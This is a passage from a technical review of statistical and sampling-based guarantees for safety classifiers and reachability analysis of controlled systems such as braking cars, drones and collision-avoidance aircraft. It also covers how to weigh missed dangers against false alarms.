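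But a controller with a pocket does not satisfy that bound. If the car stops 10 metres short of the obstacle from a speed just outside the pocket but hits it from the pocket's centre, the margin falls by 10 metres over 0.025 m/s, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 400, not 10. Each run then covers only 0.025 m/s on either side, and the same range takes 160 runs instead of four. Covering other grip values multiplies that number again.

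Executions can disprove a proposed Lipschitz constant but cannot confirm it. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave their own certification method a constant that was too low. The model's error varied up to 31.7 times as steeply as the constant allowed, but no pair of measurements contradicted the constant, and the method certified a control sequence that led into an obstacle. After the researchers halved the constant again, measurements contradicted it in only 9 of 140 test conditions.

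Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, calculate how much a reachable set must be enlarged to turn a statistical guarantee into a certain one. Suppose an analyst has estimated a reachable set and knows that at most a fraction *ε* of runs end outside it. The analyst wants to enlarge the set until no run can end outside it, but the only other thing they know is a Lipschitz constant *L* for how far outside a run can end.

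The worst case is a cone. Let the starting states *x* fill a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, and let a run from *x* end a distance *δ* − *L*·‖*x*‖ outside the set, with negative values meaning inside. Only starts within *δ*/*L* of the centre end outside, and they make up a fraction (*δ*/*L*)ᵈ of the ball. Setting this fraction equal to *ε* gives

*δ* = *L*·*ε*^(1/*d*).

With *L* = 1 and *ε* = 1 in 10,000, the worst run ends 0.01 outside the set in two dimensions, 0.22 outside in six and 0.40 outside in ten. An equally rare violation can therefore be much larger with more variables.

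At best, the fraction *ε* that testing can guarantee is inversely proportional to the number of test runs. The analyst therefore needs on the order of (*L*/*γ*)ᵈ runs to limit the enlargement to *γ*. If *L*/*γ* is 10, that means 100 runs in two dimensions, a million in six and 10 billion in ten.

With about the same number of runs, an analyst who knows *L* could spread the starting states evenly and obtain a proof that involves no probability. Dietrich and colleagues therefore see little middle ground between a fully statistical guarantee and a fully certain one. They argue that where sampling is acceptable or necessary, certainty is rarely worth the extra effort. Their calculation assumes the analyst knows only the Lipschitz constant, so other knowledge about the system could reduce the number of runs.

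### How many samples a reachable set takes

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, July 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed to recover a reachable set. The analyst draws starting states independently, runs the system for a time *T* and records where each run ends. Every reachable state must lie within a distance *r* of the estimated set, and every point of that set must lie within *r* of a reachable state.

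If *L* bounds how quickly the system's rate of change can vary with its state, two executions that start a small distance apart can be at most e^(*LT*) times as far apart at time *T*. A gap of size *r* in the final set may therefore come from a gap as small as *r*/e^(*LT*) in the starting set. In *n* dimensions, the chance that a random start lands in such a gap shrinks with the *n*th power of the gap's width.

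For a starting set with the same volume as a ball of radius *R*, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows like

(e^(*LT*)·*R*/*r*)ⁿ.

Liu and colleagues show that about this many samples are enough, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, for every reachable state to lie within *r* of a recorded endpoint. Their lower bound applies to every possible estimator. If

*N* < (e^(*LT*)·*R*/*r*)ⁿ · ln(1/(2*δ*)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

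then for each estimator there is some case in which it misses the required accuracy with probability greater than *δ*.

With *LT* = 1, *R*/*r* = 10 and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 210 samples for two state variables, 7 million for six and 250 billion for ten. A longer run also requires more samples. Raising *LT* from 1 to 3 multiplies the six-variable figure by about 160,000.

The proof of the lower bound uses two starting sets, each a ball with a small hole in a different place. The same dynamics expand both sets evenly. Until a sample lands where one of the sets has its hole, the data fit both equally well. This resembles the argument about the two cars, except that the unknown is the starting set rather than the system's behaviour. In safety verification, the analyst usually chooses the starting set and knows whether it has holes, so the theorem does not directly give how many samples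 are needed to verify a system.

The bound also does not directly apply to classifiers, which predict a label for each starting state rather than recover a set of endpoints. It assumes independent samples, so it does not cover adaptive sampling. It describes the worst case, and a particular system may need far fewer samples.

Liu and colleagues tested how much adaptive sampling helps on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds two state variables, an angle and a speed. They compared uniform sampling with a targeted method that adjusts the starting states to push the endpoints away from those already found. The error fell more slowly as the arms gained links, with either method. The fitted trends imply the following increases in the number of samples needed to halve the error:

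| State variables | Uniform sampling | Targeted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times as many | 7 times as many |
| 6 | 27 times as many | 13 times as many |
| 8 | 65 times as many | 23 times as many |

At 3,000 samples, targeted sampling had an error 31% to 39% lower than uniform sampling. With only a few samples, it was sometimes worse because it concentrated on a few extreme directions. The experiment suggests that targeting reduces the amount of sampling needed but does not stop that amount from growing, though it covers only three arms.

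### Why neural network controllers are difficult

The kinks between a ReLU network's affine pieces do not prevent it from having a Lipschitz constant, but the network can be very steep on some pieces and flat on others. Samples from the flat pieces give no information about how steep the network is elsewhere. Adding four neurons to the second car was enough to create a narrow failure.

Some controllers choose from a short list of commands, so their output jumps. When two of the aircraft system's scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in the state can replace a strong left turn with a strong right turn. After one second, the two headings differ by 6 degrees. If the aircraft then flies straight at 800 feet per second, the two possible positions are about 840 feet apart ten seconds later, more than the 500 feet that separates a safe encounter from an unsafe one. The final state jumps at such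 a switch, so no Lipschitz constant applies across it, and the upper bound of Liu and colleagues does not cover this case.

One switch can also lead to others. The aircraft system uses its previous command to choose which of its 45 networks to run next, so if two nearby aircraft receive different commands, different networks then control them. The inputs can jump as well. In one collision that Bak and Tran found, the command changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact. At that moment, the other aircraft passed directly behind, and the numerical value of the angle to it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

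Feedback can also make sampling easier, because a controller that steers neighbouring states back toward the same path keeps executions from spreading apart. In the robot-arm experiment, which used a conventional controller, the error grew much more slowly with the length of the run than in the exponential worst case. A well-trained network could have the same effect over most of the state space, but an analyst would need to know that it does so everywhere.

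A network's Lipschitz constant is hard to bound well even when the weights are available. Liu and colleagues note that upper bounds can take a lot of computation or be much too high, while estimates from samples may be too low. An overestimate is safe but requires more samples, because the number needed grows with a power of the constant.

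## What does a statistical guarantee on the classifier certify?

A test on fresh random starting states can put an upper bound on a classifier's error rate, but finitely many executions cannot prove that it makes no errors. The test works for any classifier, however it was trained, and requires no knowledge of the system's equations.

### A bound with two probabilities

Let *r* be the classifier's true error rate, which is the probability that it mislabels a starting state drawn from the sampling distribution. Nobody can observe *r* directly. After *M* independent tests, the analyst can make a statement of this form:

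With confidence at least 1 − *β*, the error rate *r* is at most *ε*.

The bound *ε* limits how often the classifier is wrong on new draws. The number *β* limits the risk that the test draw contained so few of the classifier's errors that the bound came out too low. Such guarantees are *probably approximately correct* (PAC), where "probably" refers to *β* and "approximately" to *ε*. Dietrich and colleagues describe them as the strongest guarantees available under minimal assumptions.

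The formula is simplest when the tests find no errors. A classifier with error rate *r* passes one random test with probability 1 − *r*, and it passes all *M* with probability (1 − *r*)ᴹ, which is at most e^(−*rM*). If *r* is greater than ln(1/*β*)/*M*, this probability is below *β*. After *M* tests without an error, the analyst can therefore set

*ε* = ln(1/*β*)/*M*.

With 10,000 tests and *β* = 0.001, *ε* is 6.9 in 10,000. That is about eight times the share of starting states in the braking car's pocket, so the guarantee can hold even if the classifier labels the whole pocket safe. To certify an error rate below the pocket's share, the analyst needs about 83,000 error-free tests.

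Dividing *ε* by ten takes ten times as many tests, but reducing *β* from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of tests, and reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a billion triples the number.

The derivation assumes that the analyst fixed the classifier before drawing the tests. Suppose the analyst tests 20 classifiers on the same 10,000 states and keeps one that made no errors. Each bad classifier could pass by chance, so the total risk can be up to 20 times *β*. Dividing *β* by 20 beforehand restores the guarantee and raises *ε* to 9.9 in 10,000. A classifier retrained on the errors found in a test needs a new test.

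### When the tests find errors

The *holdout method* extends the bound to tests that reveal errors. If the classifier makes *j* errors in *M* tests, *ε* is the largest error rate at which *j* or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least *β*. It solves the equation

Σ C(*M*, *i*)·*ε*^*i*·(1 − *ε*)^(*M* − *i*) = *β*, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *j*,

where C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *M*. With 10,000 tests and *β* = 0.001, one error gives a bound of 9 in 10,000, five errors give 16 and ten give 24. The sigmoid network of Phan and colleagues made five errors in 10,000 tests on the cruise controller, so its observed rate of 5 in 10,000 supports a bound of 16 in 10,000.

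The analyst can also bound the rate of missed dangers alone. About a fifth of the car's starting states are positive, so 10,000 uniform draws contain about 2,000 of them. If the classifier misses none, the bound is 6.9 in 10,000 of all starting states, or about 35 in 10,000 of the positive ones.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the holdout method on estimated reachable sets, where an error is a new run that ends outside the set. They used the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system with two state variables, and a quadrotor model with six. They had 3,000 runs to divide between estimating the set and testing it, and they set *β* to one in a billion. The table gives the resulting bounds *ε*.

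| Runs for estimating / testing | Duffing oscillator | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 2,990 | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 1,000 / 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 2,990 / 10 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 3,000 / none (wait-and-judge) | 3.5% | 5.1% |

The best splits use a substantial share of the runs for learning and a substantial share for testing. A set estimated from only ten runs is too small, so many new runs end outside it, and if only ten runs are used for testing, the bound is at least 87.4% even with a perfect result.

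The last row shows *wait-and-judge*, an alternative method that needs no separate tests. It removes each run in turn and recomputes the set to see whether the result changes. The fewer runs that affect the result, the tighter the bound. This took about 22 minutes for the oscillator and 5.5 hours for the quadrotor, while the holdout method took less than a minute on each and gave tighter bounds.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

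A holdout test has a fixed size. In a *sequential test*, the analyst examines the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Phan and colleagues used a classic version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to check whether the classifier was at least 99.7% accurate and missed dangers in at most 0.2% of all test states.

The accuracy test compares two hypotheses on either side of the requirement, 99.8% and 99.6%. It stops when the results so far are 99 times as probable under one as under the other. Each correct label raises the odds of the higher accuracy by about 0.2%, and each error halves them. A classifier that makes no errors therefore passes after about 2,300 labels, and each error adds about 350 more.

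Phan and colleagues ran both tests on six classifiers for four of their systems: the nerve cell, the pendulum, the quadcopter and the cruise controller. The table shows the systems on which each classifier passed.

| Classifier | Accuracy at least 99.7% | Missed dangers at most 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, sigmoid | All four | All four |
| Deep network, ReLU | Pendulum, cruise control | All but the nerve cell |
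| Shallow network | None | All but the nerve cell |
| Support vector machine | None | Pendulum, cruise control |
| Decision tree | Cruise control | Pendulum, cruise control |
| Nearest neighbour | None | Pendulum |

The deep sigmoid network needed between 2,300 and 5,800 samples per test. Only three of the 48 tests needed more than 10,000 samples, and the largest used 28,500. Phan and colleagues left out the powertrain and the helicopter, where accuracy was clearly too low.

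A pass certifies slightly less than the stated requirement. The test limits the chance of a wrong decision to 1% only if the classifier's true accuracy is at least 99.8% or at most 99.6%. A classifier with an accuracy of 99.65% could pass more than 1% of the time. Even at a 1% risk per test, two batches of 48 tests would produce up to about one wrong decision on average.

Balanced sampling made about half of the test states positive, so a limit of 0.2% of all test states is about 0.4% of the positive ones. Under uniform sampling, a 0.2% limit would leave room for 24 undetected pockets the size of the braking car's.

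### Using the data to set a margin

The methods so far take the classifier as it is and measure its errors. *Scenario optimisation* instead chooses a set or a threshold so that it fits all the sampled runs, called scenarios, and derives the guarantee from that choice. If the problem is convex and has *d* adjustable numbers, a sufficient number of runs is

*N* ≥ (2/*ε*)·(ln(1/*β*) + *d*).

At most *d* runs determine the solution. The other runs resemble tests that the solution has already passed, so the guarantee weakens as *d* grows. The formula does not cover a neural network's weights, because training the network is not a convex problem. It can, however, cover a single margin that the analyst adjusts after training.

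*Conformal prediction* also adjusts a margin. Suppose a network predicts how far from the obstacle the braking car will stop, with a crash counting as zero metres. On a fresh set of calibration runs, the analyst records how much each prediction exceeded the true distance. They then choose a margin *q* that only a few of these errors exceed and call a start safe only if its predicted distance exceeds *q*. A start that passes this check but leads to a crash must have a prediction error above *q*, and such errors are rare under the sampling distribution.

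The number of errors that may exceed *q* depends on the guarantee the analyst wants. With 100 calibration runs and a permitted error rate of 5%, standard conformal prediction sets *q* to the fifth-largest error. This keeps the error rate at or below 5% on average over possible calibration sets, but the analyst has only one. When Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration of their reachability method 1,000 times, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44.2% of the repetitions with the standard threshold. With a stricter, *training-conditional* version, which sets *q* to the second-largest error, it exceeded 5% in 3.7%. Anyone relying on a conformal safety monitor should therefore check which of these guarantees it has.

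Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, worked out how the three approaches relate. Conformal prediction requires the analyst to choose the permitted error rate before seeing the calibration data. If they want to use the number of errors that they happened to observe, the guarantee has to hold for every possible number at once, which makes it weaker than the holdout bound. With *β* = one in a billion, the average bounds on the Duffing oscillator were:

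- 2.26% for holdout and 2.80% for conformal prediction with 1,500 runs;
- 0.73% for holdout and 0.84% for conformal prediction with 15,000 runs.

Training-conditional conformal prediction and a one-variable scenario problem are even more similar. Both can rank the calibration errors, discard some of the largest and use the largest that remains, so with matching settings they produce the same set. In an experiment with 72,347 runs, the two sets were nearly identical. The 2026 comparison recommends the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation for computing the set and its guarantee together. Conformal prediction can improve a poor initial set, but the one-variable scenario problem can make an equivalent adjustment with fewer runs.

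### Guarantees without a separate test set

Setting runs aside for testing is expensive if each execution is a flight test rather than a simulation. A bound computed from the training data alone would avoid this expense, but traditional bounds of this kind depend on how complicated a function the classifier could represent. Phan and colleagues call them too conservative to be of much practical use.

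Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, present a more promising option. Their procedure wraps around any training algorithm. For a safety classifier, it would work as follows:

1. Train on a small part of the data.
2. Check the classifier on all the remaining examples and find the one where it fails worst.
3. Add that example to the training data and retrain.
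4. Repeat until the classifier labels every remaining example correctly.

The bound depends on how many examples the procedure had to pick. If 50 out of 3,000 are enough, the classifier has correctly predicted the other 2,950 without training on them. The procedure used those 2,950 to decide what to pick, so they are not an independent test set, but the theory corrects for this. The procedure saves data, but the guarantee still has the same two layers and is not a proof.

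### What remains uncertified

None of these bounds certifies that a given state is safe. In a deterministic system, the classifier's label for a state is always right or always wrong, so an error rate of at most 6.9 in 10,000 does not mean that each start has at least a 99.93% chance of being labeled correctly. If the classifier misses the car's pocket, it mislabels every start in the pocket.

The bounds also do not rule out missed dangers. Any *ε* above zero allows some, and there could be some even if the error rate were zero. Under a uniform distribution, the probability of drawing any one exact grip value is zero, so the classifier could be wrong at that value without affecting *r*.

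The error rate among states labelled safe can be high even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose a classifier labels only 1% of the starting states safe. If all its errors are unsafe states labelled safe, an overall error rate of 6.9 in 10,000 means that 6.9% of its "safe" verdicts are wrong. The analyst can bound this rate directly by testing only states that the classifier labels safe.

### When deployment differs from testing

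The guarantee applies to the sampling distribution, and states in deployment usually follow a different one. Suppose no set of states is more than *k* times as likely in deployment as under the sampling distribution. This includes the set of states the classifier gets wrong, so if its error probability is at most *ε* under the sampling distribution, it is at most *kε* in deployment.

For example, suppose the analyst tested the car at speeds drawn uniformly from 10 to 30 m/s, but in deployment it always approaches the obstacle at 16 to 17 m/s, on the same mix of roads. Those speeds are then 20 times as common as in testing, so a bound of 6.9 in 10,000 rises to about 140 in 10,000. If the pocket lies within this range, the car starts in it about 17 times in 10,000 instead of 0.8.

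If a delivery van approaches the same junction every day at exactly the same speed and grip, *k* is infinite and the guarantee is useless for that van. *k* is also infinite, and the guarantee useless, if deployment includes states that testing could never draw. An adversary who can choose the starting state could choose one that the classifier mislabels. If engineers retrain the controller, the true labels can change, so no value of *k* extends the old guarantee to the new system.

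Huang and colleagues measured the effect of such changes. They calibrated reachable sets for a linear system with five state variables and a target coverage of 95%, meaning that at least 95% of runs should stay inside the sets throughout. Then they changed the runs' starting states and inputs, keeping both within the same permitted ranges. The table gives the percentage of runs that stayed inside.

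| Test conditions | Calibrated on prediction errors | Calibrated on distance from predicted sets | Calibrated on states, without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts at the corners of the starting set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts and extreme constant inputs | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The guarantee for the model-free sets was valid under the calibration conditions, yet almost nine in ten runs left the sets under the conditions in the last row. A controller that pushes a system to its limits can produce such conditions in practice.

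Huang and colleagues' own method, in the second column, fits a model to the data and calibrates only the difference between the model's predictions and the measured states. If the model were perfect, this difference would be only noise and would not depend on the starting states or the controller. Its final sets are about six times as large as those of the other two methods. To guarantee coverage under every permitted controller, the analyst also needs a bound on the model's error over all permitted states and inputs. For a black box, that bound is as hard to obtain as the bounds a proof requires. The system in this experiment was linear, so a linear model could fit it closely.

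### Guarantees for a small region

Another response to changing conditions is to test near the states that the system is about to visit. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, do this for a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, in which one drone has to overtake another safely. Before the race, they use scenario optimisation to certify a region in which a learned controller should succeed. During the race, if the drone is outside that region, the software tries to extend it:

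1. Place a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary.
2. Draw 158 random states from the ball and simulate the learned controller from each.
3. If any run fails, shrink the ball to exclude the failures and test it again with fresh draws.
4. If no run fails, trust the learned controller inside the ball.

When the drone is in neither kind of certified region, another controller takes over and steers it toward one. Across 500 simulated starts, the combined system succeeded more often than every alternative Smith and colleagues tested.

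Local sampling makes small pockets easier to find. In the braking car's full rectangle, 158 uniform draws have about a 1% chance of hitting the pocket. The pocket makes up 2% of a smaller box that spans 0.5 m/s in speed and 0.1 in grip, so 158 uniform draws from that box have a 96% chance of hitting it.

Smith and colleagues use *ε* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001 for the local guarantee, so up to 10% of the states in an accepted ball could lead to failure. For a ball of fixed size, the zero-error formula gives a better bound of about 4.3% from the same 158 runs. Their bound for the larger region limits the share of all sampled states that are certified but unsafe. If the certified region contained less than 10% of the samples, every state in it could be unsafe without violating the bound.

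Smith and colleagues note that both bounds hold under the distributions used for verification, not under the one the drone meets in flight. The drone does not start from a random point in the ball. Computing a new certificate at each control step also adds a new risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample. At *β* = 0.001, about ten of 10,000 certificates could have wrong error bounds.

### Bounding the time spent in danger

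Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) learn a model of the system's behaviour instead of a classifier in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*. They run the black box from random starting states and record one output at random times. A linear program then fits a simple curve, such as a polynomial in time, and finds the narrowest band around it that contains all the measurements. Scenario optimisation gives an upper bound on how much of the system's behaviour can lie outside the band.

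For a single 10-time-unit run of an oscillator, Xue and colleagues used 10,811 measurements and a degree-six polynomial. The band extended 0.33 above and below the curve and never touched the unsafe set. With *β* = 10⁻²⁰, they could conclude that the run spends at most 1% of its time, or 0.1 time units, in the unsafe set.

To cover all starting states, the guarantee needs another error rate and confidence level. In a biological model with nine variables, Xue and colleagues used 181 runs with 271 measurement times each. They concluded with very high confidence that, from at least 70% of starting states, the system spends at most a fifth of its time in the unsafe set. The system did much better than this when they simulated 10,000 new runs, with about 98% of runs spending at most 5% of their time in the unsafe set.

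The number of runs needed depends on the number of coefficients in the curve, not the number of state variables in the system, so Xue and colleagues needed only 271 runs for a system with 101 variables. The method also shows roughly how the output evolves and how far the band stays from the unsafe region.

But a limit on time in the unsafe set does not limit how many states are positive, because even an instant there makes a state positive. A fifth of a 20-second aircraft encounter is 4 seconds, far longer than a collision takes, so every encounter could end in a collision without violating the bound. Xue and colleagues have in mind systems that can tolerate some unsafe time, such as a solar-powered vehicle that can spend some time in the shade.

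### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has a much stricter numerical target. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024), a catastrophic failure condition has to be "extremely improbable", meaning that its average probability is about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

To show by testing that a classifier is wrong in at most one in a billion executions, with *β* = 0.001, an analyst would need 6.9 billion runs without an error. At 20 seconds per run, running them one after another in real time would take about 4,400 years. A fast simulator could complete that many runs, but its inaccuracies would probably matter more than an error rate of one in a billion.

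One figure is per flight hour and the other is per execution, so converting between them requires knowing how often the aircraft meets the situation that the tests represent. If it has one encounter per 1,000 flight hours, and every missed danger leads to a collision, an error rate of one in a million encounters is enough. Demonstrating that rate takes 6.9 million clean runs. If the classifier is instead an onboard monitor that issues ten labels per second, it produces 36,000 labels per flight hour. If any wrong label could be fatal, the worst-case calculation requires an error rate below 3 in 100 trillion, which takes about 250 trillion clean runs to demonstrate.

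The conversion also depends on the type of error and what happens after it. Many of a classifier's errors are false alarms, and a missed danger causes no accident if the pilot or another system intervenes.

The aviation target also mainly concerns parts that fail at random, such as pumps and sensors, whose hourly failure rate engineers can estimate. The guidance addresses design errors through a controlled development process rather than a failure rate. A network that commands a wrong turn in one particular encounter has a design error, and it will command the same turn whenever that encounter occurs. The resulting accident rate per flight hour depends on how often aircraft meet that encounter, which tests of the classifier cannot measure.

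## How should missed dangers and false alarms be weighed?

A single error rate counts a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed danger may lead to a crash and a false alarm to a few seconds of unnecessary braking. To weigh them, an analyst needs to know how often each occurs and how much harm it does.

### What a reported rate divides by

Phan and colleagues divide missed dangers by all test states, so their false-negative rate can be low even when a classifier misses a large share of the dangers. If 1% of the states are dangerous, a rate of 0.1% means that the classifier misses one danger in ten. A classifier that labeled every state safe would miss every danger, yet it would have a false-negative rate of only 1% and an accuracy of 99%.

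The *miss rate* is the fraction of positive (dangerous) states that a classifier calls safe. Phan and colleagues report false negatives as a share of all test states, so their figures must be divided by the share of states that are positive, which is about half in their balanced test sets. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule's false-negative rate of 17.5% on the helicopter means that it called about 35% of the dangerous states safe. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* reports the miss rate directly, as the fraction of unsafe test runs with no alert by a quarter of a second before failure.

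### How many alarms are real

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of negative states that the classifier flags as positive. Calculating how often an alarm is right requires the *base rate*, the share of all states that are positive, as well as the rates of missed dangers and false alarms.

Suppose a classifier flags 99% of positive states and 1% of negative ones, and 0.1% of states are positive. Out of 100,000 states, 100 are positive, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 negative states. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. The table shows the same classifier at other base rates.

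| Share of states that are positive | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The first row corresponds to a balanced test set. An engineer who saw only that test would expect nearly every alarm to be real, but most alarms in operation would be false. For half the alarms to be real at a base rate of 0.1%, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

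### A rule for the threshold

The standard way to trade one error against the other comes from decision theory, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set it out for classifiers. Let *p* be the probability that a state is positive, *C*_FN the cost of a missed danger and *C*_FP the cost of a false alarm. Calling the state safe has an expected cost of *p*·*C*_FN, and calling it unsafe has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·*C*_FP. The second cost is no larger than the first when

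*p* ≥ *C*_FP/(*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for the probability of danger is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Braking is then worthwhile even for a starting state that is 99.8% likely to be safe. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the best classifier depends only on the ratio between two products, one for each class, of the base rate and the penalty for misclassification. If dangers become ten times rarer and the penalty for missing one becomes ten times larger, the best classifier stays roughly the same.

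This version of the rule assumes that correct verdicts cost nothing, but acting on a correct alarm usually costs something too. Elkan's general formula allows for this. If a correct alarm costs *C*_TP and a correct "safe" verdict is free, the threshold becomes

*C*_FP/(*C*_FP + *C*_FN − *C*_TP).

Suppose an emergency stop carries a loss of 1 unit, a crash carries a loss of 1,000, and the stop prevents only half of the crashes. The average loss after a correct alarm is then 1 + 500 = 501. The crash probability above which an alarm should be raised is 0.002, double what it would be if the stop prevented every crash. If acting on a correct alarm led to a greater loss than ignoring it, the best policy would be never to raise an alarm.

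Elkan warns that people often get these costs wrong. A well-known credit dataset's cost table assigned 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although either refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash. An engineer would make the same mistake by counting the delay from an emergency stop only when the alarm was false.

In a deterministic system, *p* has to mean the share of positive states among those the analyst cannot tell apart, such as all states with the same classifier score. That share depends on the sampling distribution.

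### Does a score of 0.001 mean one in a thousand?

A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the states with a given score, the share that are positive equals that score. For instance, one in ten states with a score of 0.1 should be positive. The cost rule requires calibration at the threshold itself, which is hard to achieve when the threshold is 0.001.

The networks of Phan and colleagues learn by minimising the mean squared error, which is called the Brier score when applied to probabilities. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend this score, among other measures, in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* because it rewards accurate probabilities. However, differences between probabilities near zero barely affect it. If one in 1,000 states in some group is positive, predicting 0 instead of 0.001 for all of them raises their average squared error by only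 one millionth. With a threshold of 0.001, the same change in prediction changes the verdict on every state in the group.

Balanced training data distort the scores much more. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for rare classes, explains that a classifier trained on balanced data learns the wrong base rate, so its probabilities for the rare class are too high. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives a standard correction. If the training set keeps only a fraction *w* of the negative states, a score *s* corresponds to a probability of

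*w*·*s*/(1 − *s* + *w*·*s*).

When 0.1% of states are positive, balancing the two classes means keeping about one negative state in 1,000. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.001. Anyone who trains on balanced data and leaves the threshold at 0.5 therefore treats a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without realising it.

Elkan proves a general formula for setting a threshold by rebalancing the data in this way, but recommends training on the original data and applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities. The correction is exact only if the classifier is perfect for the data it trained on and the positive training states are typical of positive states in general. Phan and colleagues' balanced samples may not meet the second condition, because backward simulation could make some kinds of dangerous state much more common than in a uniform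 sample.

Another option is to *recalibrate* by fitting a correction from scores to observed frequencies on fresh labelled states. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that one such step brought the average calibration error back to about its original level in every case tested, though none of the five datasets came from control systems. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) recalibrated networks that predict from camera images whether a controlled system will stay safe. One network's calibration error at the longest prediction horizon fell from about 0.25 to 0.018.

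That is a large improvement, but 0.018 is still 18 times the threshold of 0.001. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) also finds that calibration gets worse as the positive class gets rarer. The analyst can check the low-scoring states directly, but showing with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of them are positive takes about 6,900 random runs from that group without a single failure.

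### Capping the miss rate instead

An analyst who doesn't trust the scores that far can fix the largest acceptable miss rate and keep false alarms as low as possible. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for driver alerts and robot grasping. The method needs examples that turned out to be unsafe, each with a safety score such as the predicted distance to the nearest car.

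Suppose the analyst has 99 starts that led to a crash and wants a miss rate of at most 5%. The system raises no alarm only if a new start looks safer than at least 96 of the 99. If the new start is dangerous and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The system misses it if it lands in one of the four safest-looking places, which has a 4% chance of happening. As with other conformal guarantees, the 4% is an average over possible calibration sets.

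The method requires no base rate, calibrated probabilities or relative weights for missed dangers and false alarms. A safety score that predicts danger poorly leads to more false alarms, but the cap on missed dangers still holds. False-alarm rates were below 1% in many of Luo and colleagues' driving and grasping tests.

But a low cap requires many unsafe examples. A useful system with a cap of *ε* needs more than 1/*ε* − 1 of them, and Luo and colleagues suggest about 1.5 times that many, which is about 30 for a cap of 5% and 1,500 for a cap of 0.1%. If 0.1% of starts lead to a crash, collecting 1,500 unsafe examples takes about 1.5 million uniform draws.

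With too few unsafe examples, the system has to warn almost all the time. Luo and colleagues prove that if it uses only the ranking of the scores, *T* unsafe examples cannot give a false-alarm rate below 1 − (1 + *T*)·*ε*, where *ε* is the cap on the miss rate. With 30 examples and a cap of 0.1%, at least 97% of safe states would trigger an alarm. The flight-testing monitor uses 50 unsafe runs, so the lowest miss rate it can enforce is about 2%. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a quadcopter warning system based on 25 unsafe runs gave fewer false alarms when its score also used safe runs.

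The cap must apply specifically to positive states. Cairoli and colleagues note that a guarantee covering all labels together tends to allow a higher error rate on the rare label. If 1% of states are positive, a classifier could miss them all and still meet an overall error limit of 5%. Calibrating each label separately solves this.

A cap on the miss rate also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody has chosen one. If 2% of the states at the resulting threshold are positive, the analyst is treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Even a low cap can allow a classifier to miss an entire dangerous region. The braking car's pocket contains about 0.04% of its positive states, so a classifier with a miss rate of 0.1% could classify the entire pocket as safe and miss another one of the same size.

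### How the costs depend on the use

When engineers use a classifier to decide whether to release a design, a missed danger ends up in every car they sell. False alarms matter less at this stage, because the engineers can run the system from each flagged state to see whether it fails. At a base rate of 0.1%, checking all 1,098 alarms in the example above takes about 1% of the runs needed to check all 100,000 states, and it finds 99 of the 100 dangers. The engineers can lower the threshold as long as they can still check every alarm. The classifier still misses one danger in this example, so the design could look safe after the engineers have fixed every failure they found.

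False alarms do more harm if engineers act on them without checking. The engineers might forbid speeds at which the car is safe, or keep an older and more dangerous controller in service.

A runtime monitor has to act before anyone can check its verdict. Cairoli and colleagues describe monitors that switch the system to a failsafe mode when they predict a violation. Luo and colleagues argue that an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience. That is reasonable for an occasional alert to a driver, but a monitor that labels ten states per second with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about six false alarms per minute. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alert overload among the ways monitors can fail.

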